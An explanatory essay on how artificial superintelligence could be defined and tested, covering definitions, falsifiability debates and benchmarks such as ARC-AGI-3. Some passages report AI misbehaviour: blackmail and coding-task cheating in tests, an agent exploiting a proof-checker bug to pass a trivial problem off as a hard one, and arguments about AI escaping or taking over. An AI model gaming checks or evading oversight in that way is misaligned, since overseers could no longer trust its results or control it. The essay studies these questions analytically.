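# Testing for artificial superintelligence before any exists

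## What superintelligence means and what testing for it would involve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, from writing a report to learning the rules of an unfamiliar job. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that outperforms people at virtually all such tasks and, under stricter definitions, also outperforms large groups of experts. Neither term covers a narrow superhuman system, which beats every person in one field, such as chess, but has no comparable skill outside it.

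AGI is defined by comparison with people, so a laboratory can test for it by giving people and the machine the same work and comparing their scores. ASI is harder to test for because no undisputed example exists and the people a tester would compare it with are, by definition, worse at the work. How much harder depends a good deal on the definition of ASI.

### How high the definitions set the bar

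In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good was mostly interested in this process, which he named an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that title, which defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Neither definition includes a method of measurement. Good compares the machine with one very clever person, and Bostrom doesn't specify which humans to compare it with.

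In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that grades a system on how well it performs and how general it is. For performance, "emerging" means roughly the level of an unskilled person, "competent" at least the median of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. ASI combines superhuman performance with generality, so a chess engine and an ASI share a performance level and differ only in breadth. In *Pathways to AGI*, a critical study of the AI industry, Fletcher and Khan (2026) credit the scale with separating those two cases but object that it leaves unresolved which tasks should count and how to sample generality.

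*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from another Google DeepMind group, sets a much higher bar. It keeps AGI at roughly the level of the median person but compares ASI with organisations, partly because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Under its minimum standard, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would finish at least ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, the ASI would have to improve on 200,000 person-years of work within about a year, and do so on virtually all problems.

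The comparison limits people to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, so the standard for "better than people" would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of experts free to use any technology could build an ASI first and have it solve the problem, and then no system could ever count as beating them.

The same paper offers an alternative that avoids the date, which is to call a system an ASI once it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. Genewein and colleagues decline to use this definition because it sets the bar even higher and because people would still be needed to direct the work towards things they find worthwhile. However, an experimenter could run both sides of this comparison, which isn't possible with the 2010 bar.

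### Whether ASI exists already

Genewein and colleagues also concede that a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. A reader who adopts this lower threshold can reach a different conclusion about whether the systems of 2026 qualify.

In *Superintelligence*, a report for the Swiss defence ministry, Vallotton (2025) defines ASI as exceeding human cognitive abilities in all domains, but notes that in some contexts people call a system superintelligent when it far surpasses humans in one narrow domain. Chess computers met this looser definition in the 1990s.

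American politicians have written definitions too. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, an artificial superintelligence must meet three criteria together, or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can operate autonomously "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
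- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It has the potential to modify its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The middle criterion alone is a definition of AGI, very close to Google's, which Fletcher and Khan quote as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The "super" part comes mainly from the last criterion, which concerns control more than ability and is hard to test, because an evaluator would struggle to show that a system lacks the potential to do something plausible. The bill sets a precise technical threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, but this threshold only determines which developers must submit their systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would have to help Congress judge whether AI systems could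 reach superintelligence, but would have no scoring rule for deciding when one had.

A second bill sets a lower bar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 2026 summary of the proposal, describes a ban on any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The ban would also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the target as AI that exceeds human cognition. AGI differs from ASI mostly in matching rather than exceeding human performance, so the sponsors' wording would cover AGI too. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.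 Evaluators can look for these characteristics in existing systems.

The widest definition is in an executive order. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump directed federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order gives the new term the old term's statutory meaning, which is broad enough to include a spam filter because it covers any machine-based system that, given human-defined objectives, makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition.

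Applied to the systems of late 2026, these definitions give answers that range from a trivial yes to a fairly clear no.

| Definition | Compared with | Breadth | Does ASI exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, in Giella | Nobody | Any AI system | Yes, trivially |
| Loose usage, in Vallotton | People in one field | One domain | Yes, for decades |
| Sanders and Casar | "Human" performance, unspecified | A broad range of tasks | Arguably yes |
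| Risk Evaluation Act | "Human" performance, unspecified | Most tasks, plus autonomy and possible escape from control | Disputable |
| Lower bar in Genewein and colleagues | Individual experts | A broad set of tasks | Disputable |
| Main bar in Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts for ten years | Virtually all tasks | No |

Some rows are disputable because current systems are very strong but uneven. Genewein and colleagues list recent results, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The proof arguably meets even their main standard for that one problem, given how long mathematicians had worked on those equations. But it is only one problem, and people may agree on every fact about it while disagreeing about whether ASI has arrived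 or is far off.

### The parts of a test

Any test has tasks, a scoring rule, something to compare the score with, and an inference from the tasks to a more general claim. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, sets out the formal version with the example of a maze. A task *M* is a set of instances. Each particular maze is an instance *μ*, which parameters such as width, height and wall layout pin down, and a distribution *p<sub>M</sub>* determines how often each sort of maze comes up. When a system *π* attempts a maze, the scoring rule gives a response *R*(*π*, *μ*), say 1 for reaching the exit in time and 0 for failing. The same system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so what evaluators usually want is the expected value:

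*ψ*(*π*, *μ*) = E[*R*(*π*, *μ*)]

Burden calls this quantity performance. By itself it means little, because a success rate of 80% may reflect a good system or easy mazes. It needs a comparison, most often with a human baseline, which is the score that people of a stated kind reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. Office workers with twenty minutes and no reference books will set a very different baseline from specialists with a week and a library.

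Burden distinguishes performance on a test from capability, the underlying property that produces the performance, such as the largest maze that a system can reliably solve. Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from performance. The inference is good only if the test has construct validity (it measures what its makers claim) and external validity (the result carries over to other subjects and settings). Burden illustrates external validity with a dog that scores zero on an intelligence test written for people, partly because it cannot read. The score is a poor guide to how intelligent dogs are. A test can also overestimate an AI system's capability, since the system may get full marks by recalling answers from its training data.

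A test for ASI has to support an inference from a sample of tasks to "virtually all tasks", and ordinary statistics can help with this. If a system meets the standard on all of 300 randomly drawn tasks, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, however varied the tasks are. But nobody has a list of all tasks of human interest, with sensible weights, from which to draw them at random. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, tend to contain the tasks that somebody found practical to write down and mark.

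Testers cannot cover the space of possible tasks evenly, so they have to sample it. Burden points out that the number of test instances needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If testers try every combination of ten values for each property, two properties take 100 instances and ten take 10 billion. Gaps in coverage can also hide strange failures. Burden asks what to make of a chess computer that defeats the world champion but loses to an amateur. A high average score would not reveal such a weakness.

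Scoring is another difficulty. Most tests rely on ground truth, meaning correct answers that the testers know independently of the system being tested. Exam writers can produce an answer key because they can work out the answers, but nobody can write one in advance for tasks beyond every person's ability.

This is less damaging than it looks, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes most people several minutes, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds. When checking is this easy, a weak verifier (a person, program or model that checks an answer without having to find it) can reliably score a much stronger solver. The same is true of mathematical proofs written in a form that a computer can check. A plan for reforming a health service is much harder to check, because judging it well takes much of the same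 expertise as drawing it up, and its results appear years later, mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened. ASI, as Bostrom or Genewein and colleagues define it, would have to be superhuman at both kinds of task, but easy checks are available only for the first kind.

### What AGI has that ASI lacks

Researchers can test for AGI by comparing systems with typical adults or competent professionals. Both groups are easy to recruit, though professionals are expensive. Some systems already in use perform at or near the level of these groups on many tasks, so researchers can try a test on them and check whether high scores go with good work outside the test.

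Google DeepMind's bar for ASI involves groups of experts that don't exist, and there is no known ASI on which to calibrate a test. Genewein and colleagues call the groups hypothetical. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, 20,000 experts would cost $20 billion over ten years for a single task, and they couldn't be made to forget what they have learned since 2010. If a proposed test had a fault that would make a real ASI fail it, nobody could currently discover the fault by trying the test on one.

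But AGI has no agreed definition, and Fletcher and Khan collect the competing versions. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and an "Economic Turing Test", which a system passes for a given job if an employer hires it without realising that it is an AI. Transformative AI arrives when systems can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Leaked documents showed Microsoft and OpenAI tying AGI to $100 billion in profits. Elon Musk has argued in court filings that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was already a form of AGI. OpenAI's version of AGI is in one respect more demanding than the Sanders–Casar version of ASI, because it requires machines to outperform people rather than only match them.

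The advantage of AGI is practical, because somebody could carry out a test of any of these definitions, or something close to one, with people and money that exist. The same is true of the lower bars for ASI. A laboratory can find out whether a system is at expert level in most fields by hiring experts in a large sample of fields. It can even compare the system with the best living individual in each field, as the top level of Morris and colleagues requires, if those individuals will cooperate. The comparison becomes impossible to carry out only when the standard moves from individuals to very large groups working for years, so the common contrast between a testable AGI and a speculative ASI seems too simple.

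### Recognising, measuring and projecting

"Can anyone test for superintelligence?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One is recognition, which means deciding whether an existing system is an ASI. The answer is yes or no, so fairly imprecise tests may be enough. If a system beats the best available people at every task anyone thinks to try, including many from outside the usual benchmarks, the size of the margin matters little. To apply Google DeepMind's bar, a tester would need a substitute for the experts who cannot be assembled. Problems that research fields have already worked on for decades are an obvious candidate.

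Measurement means determining how far a system exceeds people. A human baseline soon stops being useful for this, because two systems that both outscore everyone may still be very unequal. They will also look the same on a saturated benchmark, where leading systems score close to the maximum. Measuring the distance requires a scale that extends above the human range. The Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight, is such a scale in theory. Genewein and colleagues use it to make sense of a continuum from AGI to ASI and beyond, though not as a number that anyone computes.

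The last question arises before any ASI exists, so a tester has only projections to examine. These are claims about when ASI will arrive or what it will do, derived from present data and assumptions. A tester can check the data, the assumptions and the method's past record, but some of these are easier to check than others. For example, Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows about tenfold a year, which would multiply it by 10 billion in a decade. Next year's figures will help test the growth rate, but they won't show whether 10 billion times as much effective compute would produce an ASI. Genewein and colleagues leave that open, allowing that capabilities might grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between.

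## Whether a claim about a system that does not exist can be tested

A claim is falsifiable, in the sense that the philosopher Karl Popper made famous in the 1930s, if some possible observation would contradict it. Some claims about ASI can be refuted by waiting, but no observation could refute others. Whether a claim is falsifiable depends mostly on its logical form.

### What each form of claim lets evidence do

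"ASI is possible" is an existence claim. A single ASI would prove it, but no finite search could disprove it, because the next design might always work. Failures still lower the odds somewhat if the designs that failed were the promising ones. Ruling ASI out would require a law of nature that forbids it, as conservation of energy forbids a perpetual motion machine. Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, accepts that such a law would remove the worry about advanced AI but has seen no clear case for one.

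Proving the claim from one example is also harder than proving that black swans exist, which takes only one sighting. Testers would have to sample a system's performance across a great many tasks before they could count it as an ASI.

The claim "ASI will exist by the end of 2030" is easier to refute, since people can check on 1 January 2031 whether one exists, provided they have agreed on a definition beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people won't necessarily know whether AGI has been built even after the event, partly because the concept is imprecise.

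Most forecasters give a probability rather than a flat prediction, so neither outcome refutes them outright. Suppose one forecaster gives ASI by 2030 a 70% chance and another gives it 10%. If no ASI appears by then, the first had given that outcome a 30% chance and the second 90%, so an observer who trusted them equally at first should now favour the second by three to one. If ASI does appear by then, the observer should favour the first by seven to one.

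The conditional claim "If AI takes over AI research, ASI will follow" is false only if AI takes over the research and no ASI follows, so no observation can directly contradict it before AI takes over. Even afterwards, a believer could reply that ASI was still coming, unless the claim included a time limit. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that the usual claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation each combine a direction with a speed. Slow progress would be strong evidence against the speed but only weak evidence against the direction.

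People can test some of the steps between current AI and superintelligence beforehand. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its own research, Narayanan distinguishes between delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Evidence exists for some of the early steps. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet by Narayanan's account they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. This is a fair test of whether automating tasks leads to faster progress, though in a neighbouring industry. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI ran all AI research with no human bottleneck.

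### Reasoning ahead of an example

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that nobody can state which operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than us, since anyone who could would already have built it. She concludes that the prospect is "purely speculative" and no cause for concern. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the only fact about ASI that the argument uses is that it doesn't exist yet, so the same argument would rule out every future technology. It would also rule out economists' growth forecasts, which assume that new technologies will arrive.

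Häggström's example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Einstein and Szilard warned President Roosevelt in a letter about atomic weapons, which did not yet exist.

The reply works against Hattiangadi's argument as stated, but the nuclear case is a weaker precedent for ASI than it looks. By August 1939, chemists had split uranium in the laboratory, and physicists had found that each split released spare neutrons, which could split more atoms. The crucial premise of the conditional had therefore already passed a test. It had not done so in September 1933, and it isn't clear whether the present discussion of ASI is more like 1933 or 1939.

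The engineer K. Eric Drexler named this kind of reasoning exploratory engineering and applied it to molecular machines in *Nanosystems* (1992). An exploratory engineer designs something that nobody can yet build and checks the design against known physical law. Since there is no prototype to test, the engineer leaves large safety margins so that moderate errors won't change the conclusion. The result is a lower bound on what later engineers should be able to achieve, probably with a different design.

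Spaceflight is a good illustration. In 1903, more than fifty years before the first satellite, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain. It depends on the speed of the exhaust, *v*<sub>e</sub>, and on the ratio of the rocket's fuelled mass *m*<sub>0</sub> to its empty mass *m*<sub>1</sub>:

Δ*v* = *v*<sub>e</sub> ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)

A rocket needs to gain about 9.4 km/s to reach orbit, allowing for losses, and burning hydrogen in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The fuelled rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one. This is difficult but feasible, and dropping empty stages on the way up adds a margin.

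Similar calculations can show that something won't happen. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the software developer Maciej Cegłowski attributes their confidence to laws of nuclear physics that were straightforward and fairly well understood.

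Part of this applies to ASI. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible in about 1.5 kilograms of matter running on about 20 watts. Genewein and colleagues list ways a digital system of the same ability could improve on that, such as running faster on better hardware and being copied with its memories intact. If engineers had a program at expert level in every field and ran 20,000 copies at ten times human speed, the copies would within a year do the amount of work that Google DeepMind's threshold for ASI requires.

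But those copies would only match the experts, and only if they coordinated equally well and never had to wait for a slow experiment. Running a million copies would allow for some waste, but nobody knows how many would be enough, because no counterpart to the rocket equation relates the number of copies, or the amount of computing power, to the quality of the answer. Which kinds of problem large groups of AI systems could solve better than their members is an open question, according to Genewein and colleagues. The argument therefore gives decent support to the claim that ASI is possible, but almost no support to any prediction of when it will arrive.

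Another kind of reasoning, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called Vingean uncertainty, concerns how a stronger system would behave. He named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a story about a character much more intelligent than himself. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to found, explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them, so its programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves, though they could still be confident that it would win.

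These two beliefs are harder to reconcile than they seem. Suppose that before each turn an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A very unexpected move from Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent, since the move probably has a strength the observer missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

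The prediction that Deep Blue would win was easy to test. The rules of chess define winning, everyone knew that the machine's goal was to win, and its earlier games were evidence of its strength. A spectator who understood none of the moves could check the prediction by reading the result. With a hypothetical ASI, the strength is assumed and the goals are unknown. Arbital suggests that people could recognise a superior intelligence without knowing its goals, as they might if they found an alien machine full of well-designed pipes and superconducting cables. That would help only once there was a machine to inspect.

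The more skilled player does not always win. The best chess program in the world, with only a king left, loses to any competent club player who still has a queen. Arbital notes a related exception for very simple, closed domains, such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play. The claim that carries over to ASI is that if a system is much stronger than its opponents in some domain and has comparable resources, it will tend to get the result it is aiming for. Researchers can test this claim on narrow superhuman systems, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will build an ASI.

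### The charge that the risk arguments are unfalsifiable

Critics who use the word "unfalsifiable" mostly apply it to predictions of what an ASI would do. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an ASI trained with anything like current methods would have alien goals and kill everyone in pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, think it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile ASI. They ask instead for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier, weaker systems.

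Barnett and colleagues say the book has no such theory. The book treats friendly behaviour in chatbots as weak evidence, since developers train chatbots to seem friendly, but an online appendix counts blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks as support for the theory. They compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with the suspicion, but so is almost anything else the co-worker might do.

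According to probability theory, if seeing misbehaviour would make a theory more likely, then not seeing it must make the theory less likely. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and misbehaviour would raise this to 60%. If misbehaviour had a 50% chance of showing up, its absence should lower the figure to 40%. If it had only a 10% chance, its absence should lower the figure only to about 49%. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence against their theory, provided they expected visible misbehaviour to be rare at this stage, but they can't treat it as no evidence at all.

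In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. argues that AI systems are unlikely to try to escape or take over if they don't know that they could. If so, the absence of attempts by present systems doesn't count against the pessimistic theory. Future evidence still could, because attempts should become more common as systems come to recognise real opportunities. Experimenters can vary what a system believes it could get away with and see whether its behaviour changes.

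The rival theory of human-like drives also needs to be tested against predictions made in advance. Barnett and colleagues say that the misbehaviour in the appendix looks human rather than alien. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Believers in human-like drives can cite all of this as evidence afterwards, and believers in alien drives can cite the cheating. The experiment would have been a real test only if either side had said beforehand what it expected not to see.

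Masley, by contrast, mostly concedes the charge. He argues that predictions of catastrophe from advanced AI can't be tested now in the way that physics can, but neither can forecasts of a war with China, and people rightly take those seriously. Masley also doubts that single experiments refute even good theories. If an object changed speed with no known force acting on it, physicists before Einstein would have suspected a hidden force before they gave up Newton's first law. That is true, but they had good reason to trust Newton's laws, because a great many precise predictions based on them had come true. A theory of how ASI will behave has no such record yet.

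Part of the dispute does concern what can be learned in time. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish AI too weak to kill everyone from AI strong enough to do so, and argue that safety methods tested only on the weak kind must work the first time they are used on the strong kind. Barnett and colleagues answer that power lies on a continuum. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they argue that AI systems that powerful would reveal problems while people could still fix them. This is a good answer if progress is gradual. If capabilities jump, both sides' predictions about a very powerful system, including the prediction that it will be safe, will go untested until it exists.

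A prediction with a date is falsifiable because it can be checked once the date passes. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, likens forecasts of AI catastrophe to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which falsely predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s.

### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) argues that no one has shown that intelligence comes in amounts, although the word "superintelligence" suggests having more of something. The argument relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that the amounts of a true quantity can be both ordered and added. Length meets both conditions, since two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre plank. The Mohs scale only orders minerals, according to which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step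 above corundum and about four times as hard.

Like the Mohs scale, IQ doesn't measure ratios. It places a person relative to the average of a reference group, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Brock complains that AI forecasters ignore this, as when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that went into it.

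In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he inferred a common factor, now called *g*. This factor makes it reasonable to rank people by general ability, but it doesn't give a meaning to "twice as intelligent". It also may not apply to machines, because an AI system can have one ability and lack another that usually accompanies it in people.

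A better reply is that most definitions of ASI don't require measuring amounts of intelligence, because a tester can compare the system with people task by task, using whatever measure suits each task. Kevin Kelly, in an essay that The New Atlantis summarises, goes further than Brock and calls "smarter than humans" meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension. But a system that is ahead of humans on every dimension is ahead overall, however the dimensions are weighted.

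Weights matter when neither side leads on every task. Suppose a system scores 90 and 40 on two tasks and a person scores 60 on both. With equal weights, the system averages 65 and beats the person's 60. If the second task counts three times as much as the first, the system averages 52.5 and the person wins. Brock's objection therefore mainly weakens claims about uneven systems and forecasts that extend a single line of "intelligence" into the future. It has little bearing on whether a system is an ASI.

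### Gorillas, capability and power

Bostrom has explained the danger of ASI by comparing humans to gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. Humans owe their power over other animals to intelligence, so machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to us. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the comparison depicts helplessness without showing which of the machine's abilities would cause it. Anyone making the comparison has to explain what the machine could do and how it would turn that into power over people who oppose it.

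The comparison is enough to show that a difference in ability between two species can lead to a difference in power, but not that it always does. The cases also differ in at least one obvious way, because gorillas did not design humans or decide what tools to give them. Genewein and colleagues' list of digital advantages is a partial answer to Brock, since it replaces "smarter" with properties that engineers can measure, such as reading speed, memory and the ability to share experience between copies. But these are still abilities, and it remains to be shown that they would lead to power.

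Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on that step. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* presents AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, with effects that may be very large. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they propose splitting the "slippery" concept of intelligence into capability, which is roughly what a system can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. In their later guide, they add that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, in institutions, laws and the pace at which organisations change. A system could not remove these limits by improving its own design, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

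If ASI is defined by performance, as in Google DeepMind's definition, the separation doesn't make "this system is an ASI" any harder to test. It does mean that the further claim that an ASI would escape human control needs evidence about access, money and oversight as well as test scores.

Critics dispute both halves of the argument. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* replies that profit and the race between the US and China will push AI through the barriers faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. This seems the more serious criticism, because external limits protect people only while people keep them in place. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how humans and AI will divide work excludes "superintelligent" AI, a concept they consider incoherent as usually conceived. If so, their account offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks the concept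 is coherent.

The "normal technology" view also faces a version of the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views, which predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Fast adoption would count against those views, and tests of capability could refute two of their predictions. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

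Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, objects that there is no reason evolution would have given humans the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that good forecasters already get close to the lowest error the available data allow. The tools are a weak point in the test, because a human team that may use better AI every year can hardly lose. The prediction is therefore risky only as long as "simple" keeps its present meaning.

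### What theory rules out

Physics and mathematics set limits on every possible ASI. None could send a signal faster than light, or write a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. But Genewein and colleagues argue that such results are "somewhat vacuous in practice", because they seldom settle the questions people care about.

They use the example of chess, arguing that perfect play would require a search through every line of play. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An ASI therefore won't play provably perfect chess. This limit hardly matters to its opponents, since programs that search a tiny fraction of those games already beat every human.

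Even perfect play at chess may turn out to be possible. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play in draughts on the 64-square board leads to a draw, and they examined only a tiny share of the game's roughly 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions to do it. Chess has vastly more positions, but we can't tell from that number alone how many of them a proof would have to cover.

The same gap appears outside games. Every known method for finding the shortest route through many cities can take impractically long in the worst case. Yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists.

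An informative limit would show both that a problem is hard and that it has no good approximate solution. Computer scientists have some results of this kind, but they depend on assumptions about which problems are hard. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of one such assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

There may be no general way to fill this gap. Genewein and colleagues draw a parallel with data compression. A program too short to reproduce a piece of data exactly may still reproduce it approximately, but no formula gives the quality of the best approximation at each length, so the programs have to be run to find out. If many practical problems are like this, nobody can work out in advance how well an ASI would do on them.

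The limits that matter most in practice are time and information. If a treatment's effects take ten years to appear, and no simulation is accurate enough to replace the trial, even an ASI has to wait ten years. It also can't recover a measurement that nobody took. These limits don't settle whether an ASI could cure ageing, because nobody knows how much of the biology it could simulate or infer from existing data. Genewein and colleagues conclude that predicting what ASI can do may have to start from experiments on actual systems, supported by theory.

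## Tests scored against human performance and where they stop working

Most tests for AGI compare a system's results with those of people who have done the same work. Three of the best known set the human standard in different ways, and none extends far enough to measure an ASI.

### Scoring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at a well-educated adult, which is higher than the typical person. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10% to an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI.

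GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from experience. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only those two scores.

The test is a list of tasks with examples, and anyone can grade a system on them using the best materials available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals.

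Critics have mostly objected to adding the ten scores into a total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly argues that an average lets exceptional strength in one area hide a complete absence of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores.

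They also warn that AI systems can work around missing abilities. A system with no long-term memory can keep a whole project in its working memory, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. A task that measures memory in people may therefore measure something else in a machine, which is a problem of construct validity. They say the first workaround fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

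The AGI Score can't distinguish an ASI from an AGI, because both would score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out the combined knowledge of all educated people, so a system that knew more than every professor in every field would get the same ten points for general knowledge as one well-read adult. They quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but assign no score to it.

### Learning unfamiliar games

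The ARC Prize Foundation builds its tests from tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation recruited about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. It did not select them for skill at puzzles, and it paid them $115 for each 90-minute session. The baseline for each level of each game is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level.

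Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, the leading models of May 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. GPT-6.2 also scored 98.5% and 95.8% on the two earlier tests in the series.

The top scores depend partly on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, but 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own system for preserving its reasoning between turns. ARC Prize now reports both results, since the first allows a fair comparison between companies and the second is closer to what a customer gets.

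Counting actions has an advantage over counting wins because a system can keep lowering its count after it passes the human level. With OpenAI's system, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions on average. But every level has a shortest possible solution, so this scale ends not far above the human range.

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The foundation is working on harder tests, but it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. If its designers can't find anything that people learn more efficiently than AI, that will be good evidence of AGI, and there will be no gap left for this method to measure.

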